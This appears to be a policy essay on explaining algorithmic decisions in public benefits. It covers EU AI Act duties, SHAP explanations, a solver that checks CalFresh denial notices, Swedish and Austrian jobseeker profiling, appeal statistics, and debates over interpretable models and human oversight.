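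The duty to chatbot users is one of the transparency rules that generally apply from 2 August 2026, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms. The original Act required organizations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The new wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them only to take measures to support that knowledge. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

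Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The agency that uses the system must provide them, not the developer, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. The right seems to have applied since August 2026, because the amended start dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* don't postpone Article 86. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those won't apply until December 2027. A claimant who relies on Article 86 before then could face the objection that no system is legally high-risk yet. She would do better to use the GDPR, at least if the decision was fully automated.

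The amendments let organizations that use AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help agencies find errors that no single claimant can see, though agencies are not required to do it. The law's introduction cites biased eligibility and risk-scoring tools as a reason for the change.

### Do these laws require an interpretable model?

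None of these rules requires an explainable model. Goldberg requires the agency to give its reasons and evidence, whatever software it used. The AI Act's article on oversight refers to tools for interpreting a system's output, which suggests that lawmakers expected some systems to need them.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling comes closest to such a requirement. If a company has to explain the principles it actually applied, an approximate explanation from LIME or SHAP may not be enough, because it can misdescribe the model. An interpretable model would remove that problem, but a logistic regression, for example, is still a formula, and the Court held that a complex formula is not an explanation. The agency would still have to explain in words how the formula had treated the claimant.

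### Why a list of influential features is not a legal reason

A legal reason for refusing a benefit connects a rule to a fact. For example, the agency might refuse Ruth's claim because households of four with monthly incomes above $3,500 don't qualify and the agency found from her pay stub that she earns $6,500. She could dispute each part by arguing that the limit is wrong, that her household is larger, that some of the money doesn't count or that the agency misread the stub.

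A SHAP list might show her that the income mismatch added 30 points to her risk score and a recent job change added 20. Even if both numbers are correct, the list doesn't identify a rule, an income figure or a document. It may also include factors that aren't legal grounds for refusal. Changing jobs doesn't make anyone ineligible for SNAP, however well it predicts payment errors. Legal conditions also don't usually offset one another as risk points do, so a household over the income limit can't qualify by meeting all the other conditions.

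A benefits agency can refuse an entitlement only on grounds that the law provides, so a list of factors from its model may not be enough to explain a refusal. Such a list can be enough under American credit law, which requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons. Short statements about high debts or too little credit history are normal. Within the limits of discrimination law, a lender can choose its own criteria, so the factors in its model can be its reasons.

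The difference is smaller when the law largely lets an agency choose who gets scarce places on a training program. The score and the cutoff then serve as the rule, so a useful explanation would have to include both, along with the facts behind the score.

*Too Far Away from the Job Market* reproduces a model letter in which Sweden's Social Insurance Agency explains a cut in disability compensation clearly enough for the recipient to contest it. To get half compensation, a person must have lost at least half of her capacity to work. The recipient had been working 24 hours a week for more than three months, so the agency concluded that she had recovered more than half of her capacity. She could dispute the hours or present medical evidence that she couldn't keep them up. She could also see that the agency would not have cut the benefit on this ground if she had worked half time or less.

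### Checking denial notices with a logic solver

A computer can check at least part of the reasoning behind a refusal if the refusal has to follow from a rule and a fact. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system that checks notices from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, translated the state's regulations and the reason given in each notice into logical statements. Each rule kept a reference to its source. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions among logical statements, then tested whether the rules, the facts of the case, the stated reason and the outcome could all be true. If they couldn't, it listed the rules involved in the conflict.

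Their main example is a man in San Diego County who lived alone and had a part-time job in a shop. In June 2020 the county told him that it was ending his benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The county had worked out his monthly income like this:

| Source | Calculation | Monthly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 14 hours × $12 × 2 weeks × 2.167 | $728.11 |
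| Unemployment benefits | $900 every two weeks × 2.167 | $1,950.30 |
| Total | | $2,678.41 |

The factor 2.167 converts two-weekly amounts to monthly ones, since a year has 26 two-week periods and 12 months. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla compared the total with a limit of $2,082. In logical form, the rule is:

gross income > limit for the household's size → not eligible

Because $2,678.41 is above $2,082, the county's decision is consistent with the rule, and the solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed only the outcome, to "eligible", the solver found a contradiction and correctly identified the section of the regulations that contains the income limit.

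The hearing record shows how much the result depends on which rule is applied. The county's calculation used an income limit of $1,354. California had two limits at the time, and the higher one, $2,082, applied to a broader category of households. The man's income was over both, so the choice of limit made no difference to him, but it would have mattered for someone with an income of $1,800.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested the system on 50 cases from California's public register of appeal decisions, ten for each of five kinds of eligibility rule. They ran each case with its real outcome and again with the outcome reversed.

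| Type of rule | Correct verdicts | Score for naming the right provision (F1, from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |

They report an overall accuracy of 97.7% and say the system consistently included the right provision. The F1 score falls when the system misses the right provision or names irrelevant ones, so the low score for income, 0.51, must come mostly from irrelevant ones. That would mean only about one in three of the provisions it named was the expected one. A lawyer could still save time with such a list, but would have to read all of it.

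The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the researchers made every faulty notice by reversing an outcome. This produces notices an agency is unlikely to send, such as one telling a claimant that she qualifies because her income is too high. Real faulty notices usually refuse someone for a reason that is wrong, incomplete or unsupported, and the researchers didn't knowingly include any of these. They also didn't compare the solver's verdicts with the hearing judges' decisions.

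The rule in the income example wouldn't catch the most obvious wrongful denial either. Suppose the man had earned $1,000 and the county had still refused him for having too much income. The rule covers only incomes above the limit, so the solver would find no contradiction unless it also had a rule requiring the county to accept people who meet all the conditions. The researchers could add one, but they would then need to encode every condition and exception, which is much harder than encoding one limit.

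The solver also does not check the facts it is given. If Ruth's file lists an income of $6,500, a refusal under a $3,500 limit is logical whether or not that income is correct. The San Diego notice also passed, although the reason quoted from it gives neither the man's income nor the limit. Comparing every figure with a supporting document and requiring the agency to print the income and the limit in the letter would have helped him and Ruth more.

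Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge most of these limits and describe the system as a proof of concept. An agency could already use something like it to stop notices whose reasons contradict their outcomes or cite no valid rule. It would work whether the decision came from written rules or a black-box model, because it examines only the stated reason.

### What Swedish jobseekers learned from their letters

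*Too Far Away from the Job Market* analyzes letters about Prepare and Match, a Swedish program that offers jobseekers training or guidance. A neural network estimated each person's chance of finding work within six months, using 26 facts about the person and data about the local area. A simple rule then used this estimate and how long the person had been unemployed to sort people into three groups: too near the job market to need the program, suitable for it, or too far from the job market to benefit.

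The letters named four factors that had "primarily" contributed to the assessment, such as age and city of residence. They didn't give the values the agency had used or show whether each factor had counted for or against the person. If the agency had recorded a jobseeker's age wrongly, the jobseeker couldn't have found out from the letter. Jobseekers the agency refused got a written explanation only if they asked.

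Some of the information was misleading as well as vague. Every letter listed the length of unemployment first, whether or not it had mattered most in that case. LIME chose the other three factors by estimating what had influenced the neural network, not the final decision. For example, a 50-year-old might have been unemployed for two weeks and have an estimated 40% chance of finding work. The rule would class him as too near the job market because he had only just lost his job. His age would have lowered his estimated chances, and lower chances counted in favor of giving him a place. Yet a letter that listed his age would suggest that it had helped to exclude him.

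The letters also left out the cutoffs between the groups. The agency adjusted these cutoffs partly to control how many people joined the program. If it tightened them, a person could lose a place without any change in her circumstances. The reason could be budgetary, as with the American home-care cuts.

Better wording could fix much of this without a new model. A letter could explain that the agency scores the need for support from 0 to 10, that this person scored 4, and that the program currently takes people with scores from 3 to 7. But it would still be hard to explain how the neural network produced the score. The agency had tested two simpler models on the same data. A linear model was right 66% of the time and a small decision tree combined with six linear models was right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the neural network.

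Denmark's employment service used a decision tree based on five facts, small enough to print in a letter. In Poland, the authorities scored 24 answers from a questionnaire and added up the points. This would have been just as easy to explain, but they kept the points secret.

The Swedish study examined the wording of the letters without asking jobseekers how they understood them. Some may have understood more than the analysis suggests, and others may have misunderstood the letters without realising it.

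### What people understood about Austria's algorithm

Austria planned to use logistic regression to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work, but put the system on hold after legal objections. The system compared each person with a standard group of young men with secondary education. Being a woman lowered the score, and so did having to care for children or others, but the system counted care duties only for women.

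Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explained this algorithm to 30 people, including five jobseekers and five employees of the employment agency or similar institutions. Everyone saw a flowchart that followed an invented jobseeker, Hannah, from registration to her final group. Ten read written comments on it, ten heard a researcher explain it and could ask questions throughout, and ten clicked through an interactive version. All 30 then estimated other jobseekers' chances, explained the algorithm in their own words and judged whether its decisions were fair.

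The people who read the written explanation had the most trouble. One, a car mechanic, said he found it hard to understand something like this just by reading and preferred to ask until he got it. Of the 20 people in the other two groups, only one would have preferred a written explanation. This is discouraging because benefit agencies mostly explain their decisions in writing, but the groups were small and the researchers didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. Participants also couldn't look back at the explanation during the tasks, whereas a claimant can reread her letter or show it to someone.

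Everyone could give a basic opinion about whether the algorithm was fair, but the opinions varied greatly in depth. The same mechanic called one classification fair because it matched his own view. Another mechanic, who had discussed the algorithm with a researcher, considered the jobseeker's problems, decided that the score was still too low and criticized the employee who had confirmed it. Two cases are too few to show that the conversation made the difference, but the contrast fits the wider pattern.

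The same four researchers later explained the algorithm to 43 people in *The Role of Explanations in Supporting Novices in Individual and Collective Deliberations about AI*. Participants could choose from 36 short questions and answers. Twelve worked alone and the rest worked in eight groups. Those working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, while working in groups helped participants find arguments for and against using the system. An agency that wants claimants' views on a planned system might therefore give them time to read alone before they meet.

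Neither study asked anyone to contest a decision. A person can understand how an algorithm uses age and still not know that the agency has her age wrong. To find that error, she needs to see the data the agency used in her case.

### From a confusing letter to an appeal

People who have been refused benefits describe more basic obstacles. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten Americans who had applied for SNAP and been rejected at least once. The reasons they got were often so vague that they didn't know what to fix, and some applied again without knowing. Nine of the ten had at least a bachelor's degree, so lack of education can't have been the main problem. The study recruited them through an online forum about SNAP, which suggests that they were better than most at looking for help.

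Some participants asked about rules that the agency's caseworkers applied inconsistently. One asked whether money borrowed from a relative counts as income, an issue that also caused problems for people in South Africa. Others didn't know they could challenge the amount of an approved benefit. Getting an answer could take hours on the phone, and some people received too little notice of their hearings.

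Jo and colleagues then let the participants question a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot had a state's SNAP policy manual and warned users that its answers could be wrong. The participants found its explanations much clearer than a sample rejection letter, but five of the ten accepted its answers without wanting to check them. Others wanted links to the regulations or planned to call the SNAP office. Such a chatbot can explain an income limit, but it can't tell Ruth which income the agency used unless it can see her file.

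Figures on appeals are easiest to find for public health coverage. The US health department's inspector general and KFF both studied refusals to approve treatment in advance. The inspector general looked at private health plans that run Medicaid for the states, and KFF looked at Medicare Advantage, the private version of public insurance for older people.

| Program | Refusals that people appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed on appeal |
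|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid health plans, 2019 | 11% | 36% | 4% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 82% | 10% |

(The last column is the product of the other two.) Britain's main disability benefit shows a similar pattern. Claimants appeal fewer than one in ten decisions but win roughly two-thirds of the cases that reach a tribunal hearing. Appeals elsewhere are far from certain to succeed, as the early home-care appeals in Arkansas showed.

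A high success rate on appeal doesn't show that most refusals are wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. It also doesn't show that the refusals nobody appealed were right. If the appeal decisions in the Medicaid figures were right, between 4% and 93% of refusals were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow that range. Michigan could narrow the range for its fraud findings only because it rechecked the ones that nobody had appealed.

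A clearer letter could also prevent hopeless appeals. The San Diego man didn't dispute either income figure at the hearing. He said someone had told him his unemployment benefits wouldn't count. A letter that listed them as income and cited the rule might have settled the matter in July instead of at the September hearing. He kept his CalFresh benefits in the meantime, but acknowledged he might have to repay them.

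Ruth's costliest mistake would be to apply again instead of appealing. SNAP benefits normally start from the date of the application. If she is due $400 a month and reapplies after two months, she loses $800 even if the agency approves her new claim. A successful appeal would restore that money. The new application would also go through the same software, which could misread her pay stub again.

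## When should an agency choose an interpretable model?

Ruth lost her food assistance because a language model misread her pay stub and a written rule was then correctly applied to the wrong income. A more interpretable risk model would not have helped her. Whether an agency needs one depends largely on what it uses the output for, such as refusing a benefit, sending a file to a reviewer or offering someone help. Most people who have argued about interpretable models had courts or hospitals in mind, and their arguments fit some of these uses better than others.

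### The case for requiring one

Rudin wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with explanations attached. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) supports this by noting that researchers developed machine learning for tasks such as recognizing handwriting and placing online advertisements, where one mistake hardly matters, while even one may be too many in a high-stakes decision.

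Rudin also argues that interpretable models help people see what a risk score leaves out, an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. Every score omits something, and people can allow for the omission only if they know about it. COMPAS, which scores the risk of reoffending, doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. A caseworker with a short scoring table can see at once that it has no line for self-employment, though a list of a black-box model's inputs would give her much of the same benefit.

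Rudin also distrusts the incentives of companies that sell secret models. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter, which described the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. BreezoMeter profits from secrecy and doesn't suffer the consequences of its errors. But this error was clear from other air-quality models, without anyone reading BreezoMeter's, so the episode is at least as good an argument for testing models as for making them interpretable.

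Rudin proposes banning black-box models in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A benefits agency could include the milder rule in its next contract.

An agency can accept a somewhat less accurate interpretable model if it corrects more of that model's wrongful denials. Suppose it eventually corrects 20% of wrongful denials with an interpretable model and 10% with a black box. The interpretable model could then produce up to 12.5% more wrongful denials initially without leaving more claimants wrongly refused (0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125). If the agency corrects the same share with both models, the interpretable model has no such margin.

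Rudin concedes that good interpretable models take more computing and more expert time, and that many organizations have no analysts who can build them. She thinks the expense is worthwhile when the stakes are high. A small agency might still do more for claimants by spending the money on reviewers.

### The case for accuracy and testing

The main argument against choosing an interpretable model comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century because experience showed that it worked, though they did not know how. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they had a plausible theory that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials eventually refuted that theory. On this view, testing whether something works is a better guide than being able to explain it, and a hospital that picks a less accurate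 model because staff can understand it harms the patients whose illnesses the model misses.

Defenders of this view also argue that the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk was correct, given the intensive care those patients normally received. In their view, the only mistake would have been to use the rating to decide who needed that care. They would approve a model for one specified task, test it against current practice and discourage every other use. An employment office that followed this advice wouldn't refuse benefits based on a score it had tested for offering help.

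Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism and prefers models that are interpretable by design. He worries that opaque models make it harder to ensure that results hold in new settings, and harder for clinicians to make good decisions with a model's help. The first worry applies to a jobseeker model when the labor market changes. The second has less support in benefit administration, where experiments have seldom found that explanations improve decisions.

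The comparison with medicine is also imperfect. A doctor can see whether a patient recovers, while an agency's files often record only what a caseworker decided. Doctors can reasonably prescribe a drug when nobody knows why it works, but an agency can't lawfully refuse an entitlement without a reason.

Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, raises two further objections in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. One is that larger models usually perform better but are harder to understand, so governments can oversee them only by monitoring results afterwards, which they rarely do systematically. This objection holds for reading documents but not as a general rule, because the accuracy gap is usually too small on tables of meaningful facts.

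Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that politicians often agree on a policy by leaving its aims vague, but an algorithm must be given precise ones. When the pandemic stopped school exams, the British government used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. The algorithm gave most weight to each school's past results to prevent grade inflation. Strong pupils at weak schools lost university places, while private schools with small classes escaped the adjustment. The government abandoned the results within days.

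No explanation could have reconciled fairness to each pupil with a fixed distribution of grades for each school. But Coyle notes that statisticians might have warned of the consequences if the government had stated its aim beforehand. A SNAP agency that trains a model to pick claims for review also has to choose an aim, such as finding the most errors or the most money. That choice is difficult with either a black box or a scoring table, so the agency has reason to publish its aim whichever model it uses.

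### Can a simple model be less fair?

Outsiders can inspect a readable model, but its simplicity can make it less fair, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) show in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. In their analysis, a simple rule ignores some characteristics, puts people who differ on them into the same cell and gives everyone in the cell its average score. One group is disadvantaged in that a smaller share of its members have the characteristics that earn a high score, although membership itself doesn't affect anyone's true score.

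They prove that for every simple rule, some more complex rule does at least as well on two measures: the true scores of the people selected and the number selected from the disadvantaged group. This holds however many people the agency can select, and for some number the more complex rule does strictly better.

Suppose an agency can approve 80 of 200 claims without further checks and wants as many of those 80 as possible to be correct. Half the claimants are migrants. A claim is 90% likely to be correct if it comes with an employer's letter confirming the claimant's hours, and 70% likely if it doesn't. Sixty of the 100 non-migrants have a letter, but only 20 of the 100 migrants do.

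| Rule for choosing 80 claims | Share that are correct | Share that come from migrants |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the letters and choose at random | 78% | 50% |
| Choose everyone with a letter | 90% | 25% |
| Choose the migrants with letters, then fill the other 60 places at random | 80% | 58% |

The rule in the bottom row beats random choice on both measures, as the proof shows it must. But it favors a migrant with a letter over a non-migrant with the same letter, which discrimination law may forbid. Using the letter for everyone, the obvious way to make the simple rule more complex, halves the migrants' share. The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, but a vendor's complex model may not be one.

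Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other result is a more practical warning that ignoring information can give an agency a reason to treat groups differently. If the agency ignores the letters, a non-migrant's claim is 82% likely to be correct and a migrant's 74%, so an agency that cares only about accuracy has a reason to favor non-migrants. If it uses the letters, knowing who is a migrant doesn't make its decisions more accurate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to a college that stops reading admission essays. Disadvantaged applicants who write well lose a way to show it, and the college gains a reason to hold their background against them.

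The paper states that its definition covers only one kind of simplicity. An additive model can use dozens of facts and still show a curve for each. The proof also assumes that the true scores are known. But in the earlier example of the self-employed claimants, the agency's records were wrong, so the table that ignored a fact was the fairer model. Still, an agency that simplifies a model by dropping a fact should check which group loses.

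### Is human oversight a reason to accept a black box?

Agencies often defend a black-box model on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that rely on such oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasize staff discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

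Green concludes that requiring staff to oversee algorithms creates a false sense of security. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This also shifts blame from the agency to its staff. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a second opinion when critics objected.

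Some official guidance treats frequent agreement between staff and an algorithm as a sign that the staff aren't really overseeing it. If an eligibility system is correct on 95% of claims, a target for overrides would push staff to introduce errors. Green argues that an agency should improve an algorithm that needs many overrides, and stop using it if it can't be improved.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and get public approval before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that people can oversee it as intended. The more discretion a decision requires, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would let it decide largely alone.

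The evidence on oversight is now a little more encouraging than Green's conclusion suggests. In the Colorado trial, child protection teams made better choices about which families to visit when they had an unexplained score than when they had none. Green's proposal still holds, because the trial is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce, but that evidence should come before a tool is adopted across the whole agency.

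Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, accept much of Green's criticism but keep human oversight as one safeguard among several. If an algorithm regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too little home care, they want senior staff to correct the algorithm rather than have front-line workers correct each case. They also suggest that an agency consider presuming in the claimant's favor when its reviewers fall behind, which would shift the burden of delay from the claimant to the agency. SNAP agencies have a strong reason to resist this, because any resulting overpayments would raise their payment error rate.

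### What would the explanation be for?

A vendor can't tell from a request for "explainability" alone what an agency needs explanations for. Amarasinghe and colleagues list five uses: finding faults in a model, deciding whether to adopt it, deciding whether to act on a particular output, choosing what action to take, and helping the affected person dispute or change the result. In 2023, they found no interpretable or post-hoc method with strong real-world evidence for any of these uses.

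An imperfect explanation can still help developers find faults, but it can also lead officials to trust and adopt a bad model. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize studies that only ask participants with nothing to lose whether they trust a system. Error rates on the agency's own benefit claims are a better basis for choosing a model.

Even the best studies of how explanations affect decisions about whether to act had gaps. In one, anesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen better when they saw a model's prediction with an explanation, but the researchers didn't test the prediction alone. In another, professional analysts looked for credit card fraud in a sample that was half fraudulent, compared with about 15% in their real work. Amarasinghe and colleagues would require studies to use a real task, the people who normally do it, real data and a comparison that isolates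 the explanation's effect. The European employment-service trial met the first three requirements, but its six job centers were too few for a strong comparison.

Green would start with tests on laypeople recruited online, because such tests are quick and can reveal problems, and then move on to practitioners. Amarasinghe and colleagues disagree, because they think tests on inexperienced users give little insight into how explanations will work in practice. An agency could use lay tests to discard bad designs, but shouldn't rely on them to decide whether to launch a tool.

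When staff use an explanation to choose an action, they risk mistaking a predictor for a cause. A student may be at risk of dropping out because of bullying, illness or a difficult bus journey. An explanation that lists poor attendance doesn't show which, but a teacher can ask the student. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no user studies of explanations used in appeals.

### Four decisions

The table applies these arguments to four things an agency might do with software.

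| Decision | Cost of a wrong output | Does the law demand a reason? | Who can check the output? | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a fixed legal rule | The whole benefit | Yes, a rule and the facts | The claimant for the facts, a lawyer or auditor for the rule | Testing, and a letter with the facts |
| Refusing a claim on a prediction | The whole benefit, or a place on a program | Yes, and a prediction is seldom a lawful one | Hardly anyone, in a single case | Finding out the facts instead |
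| Choosing claims for review | Delay, paperwork and sometimes lost benefits | Usually only for the decision that follows | The reviewer, after reading the file | Random audits |
| Offering extra help | Help that someone misses or doesn't need | Seldom, unless places are scarce | The claimant and her counselor | More staff |

An agency applying a fixed legal rule shouldn't use a learned model, interpretable or not, because software can apply the written rule directly. Auditors can test that software with invented households, as researchers did in Pennsylvania.

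An agency that uses a language model to read the documents can test it on pay stubs that people have already read correctly. If the model misreads 2% of stubs for two-week pay periods, a test with 150 of those stubs has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only a third of the 150 stubs cover two-week periods, the chance of finding such an error falls to 64%. The agency should still print the amount and pay period in the claimant's letter.

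Random audits of denials would catch some of the errors that testing missed. States already review samples of SNAP denials, suspensions and terminations, which the program calls negative cases. West Virginia OIG (2026) reported that reviewers had completed 56 such reviews in June. If 17% of these decisions were inaccurate, a monthly sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a year's sample would reduce it to about 3. A state could compare error rates before and after it introduced a new tool.

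If an agency refuses everyone whom a well-calibrated model rates as 90% likely to be ineligible, one in ten of the people it refuses is entitled to the benefit, and none of them can point to a wrong fact. Making the model interpretable doesn't solve this. The agency should use the score only as a reason to review the file, and hire enough staff to do so.

Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for the exceptional benefit that the law lets an agency ration by score, such as a place on a training program. The agency should accept some loss of accuracy for a model whose points, cutoff and recorded facts it can explain in a letter. It must also test the data, because a model can be easy to follow and still unreliable, as Idaho's budget formula was. An agency never learns how the people it turned away would have done on the program, so it should give a few places at random to people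 near the cutoff and compare the results.

U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?* describes three ways states pick SNAP cases for extra checks: random samples, risk scores and simple flags, such as more than four people in the household or expenses above income. A flag for large households is easy to understand, but it selects every large family for review, including those with simple finances. Kleinberg and Mullainathan warn about this kind of crude grouping.

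When a model picks claims for review, the agency can measure how well it works. A reviewer finds out within days whether a claim contains an error, so the agency can compare the error rate among the claims the model picked with the rate in a random sample, separately for each group of claimants. Rotterdam or Amsterdam would have learned more about wrongful suspicion from this comparison than from any inspection of the model. States could build on the random sample of participating households they already review each year, part of which federal staff recheck (FRAC, 2026).

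The agency should still prefer an interpretable model if it finds nearly as many errors as a black box, because outsiders can object to an input before it affects anyone, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did. If the black box finds many more, the agency can reasonably use it as long as it keeps the random checks, publishes the results and gives reviewers a specific discrepancy to verify. Adding reviewers may not be the best way to reduce payment errors, though. Feeding America (2026), an anti-hunger group, blames these errors on staff shortages, outdated technology, incomplete files and complicated rules. If that is right, hiring enough staff to process claims properly would prevent errors that reviewers now have to find.

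**Offering extra help.** Black-box models are least objectionable here, because an unnecessary offer of training does little harm, but they also have little advantage over simple ones. In the German employment data, a one-page decision tree found nearly as many high-risk jobseekers as the complex model, and helping more people usually did more good than improving the predictions. An office with a fixed budget should start with the simple tree and spend what it saves on counselors. It should also let jobseekers ask for help, since they may know about an illness or a failing employer that isn't in any record.
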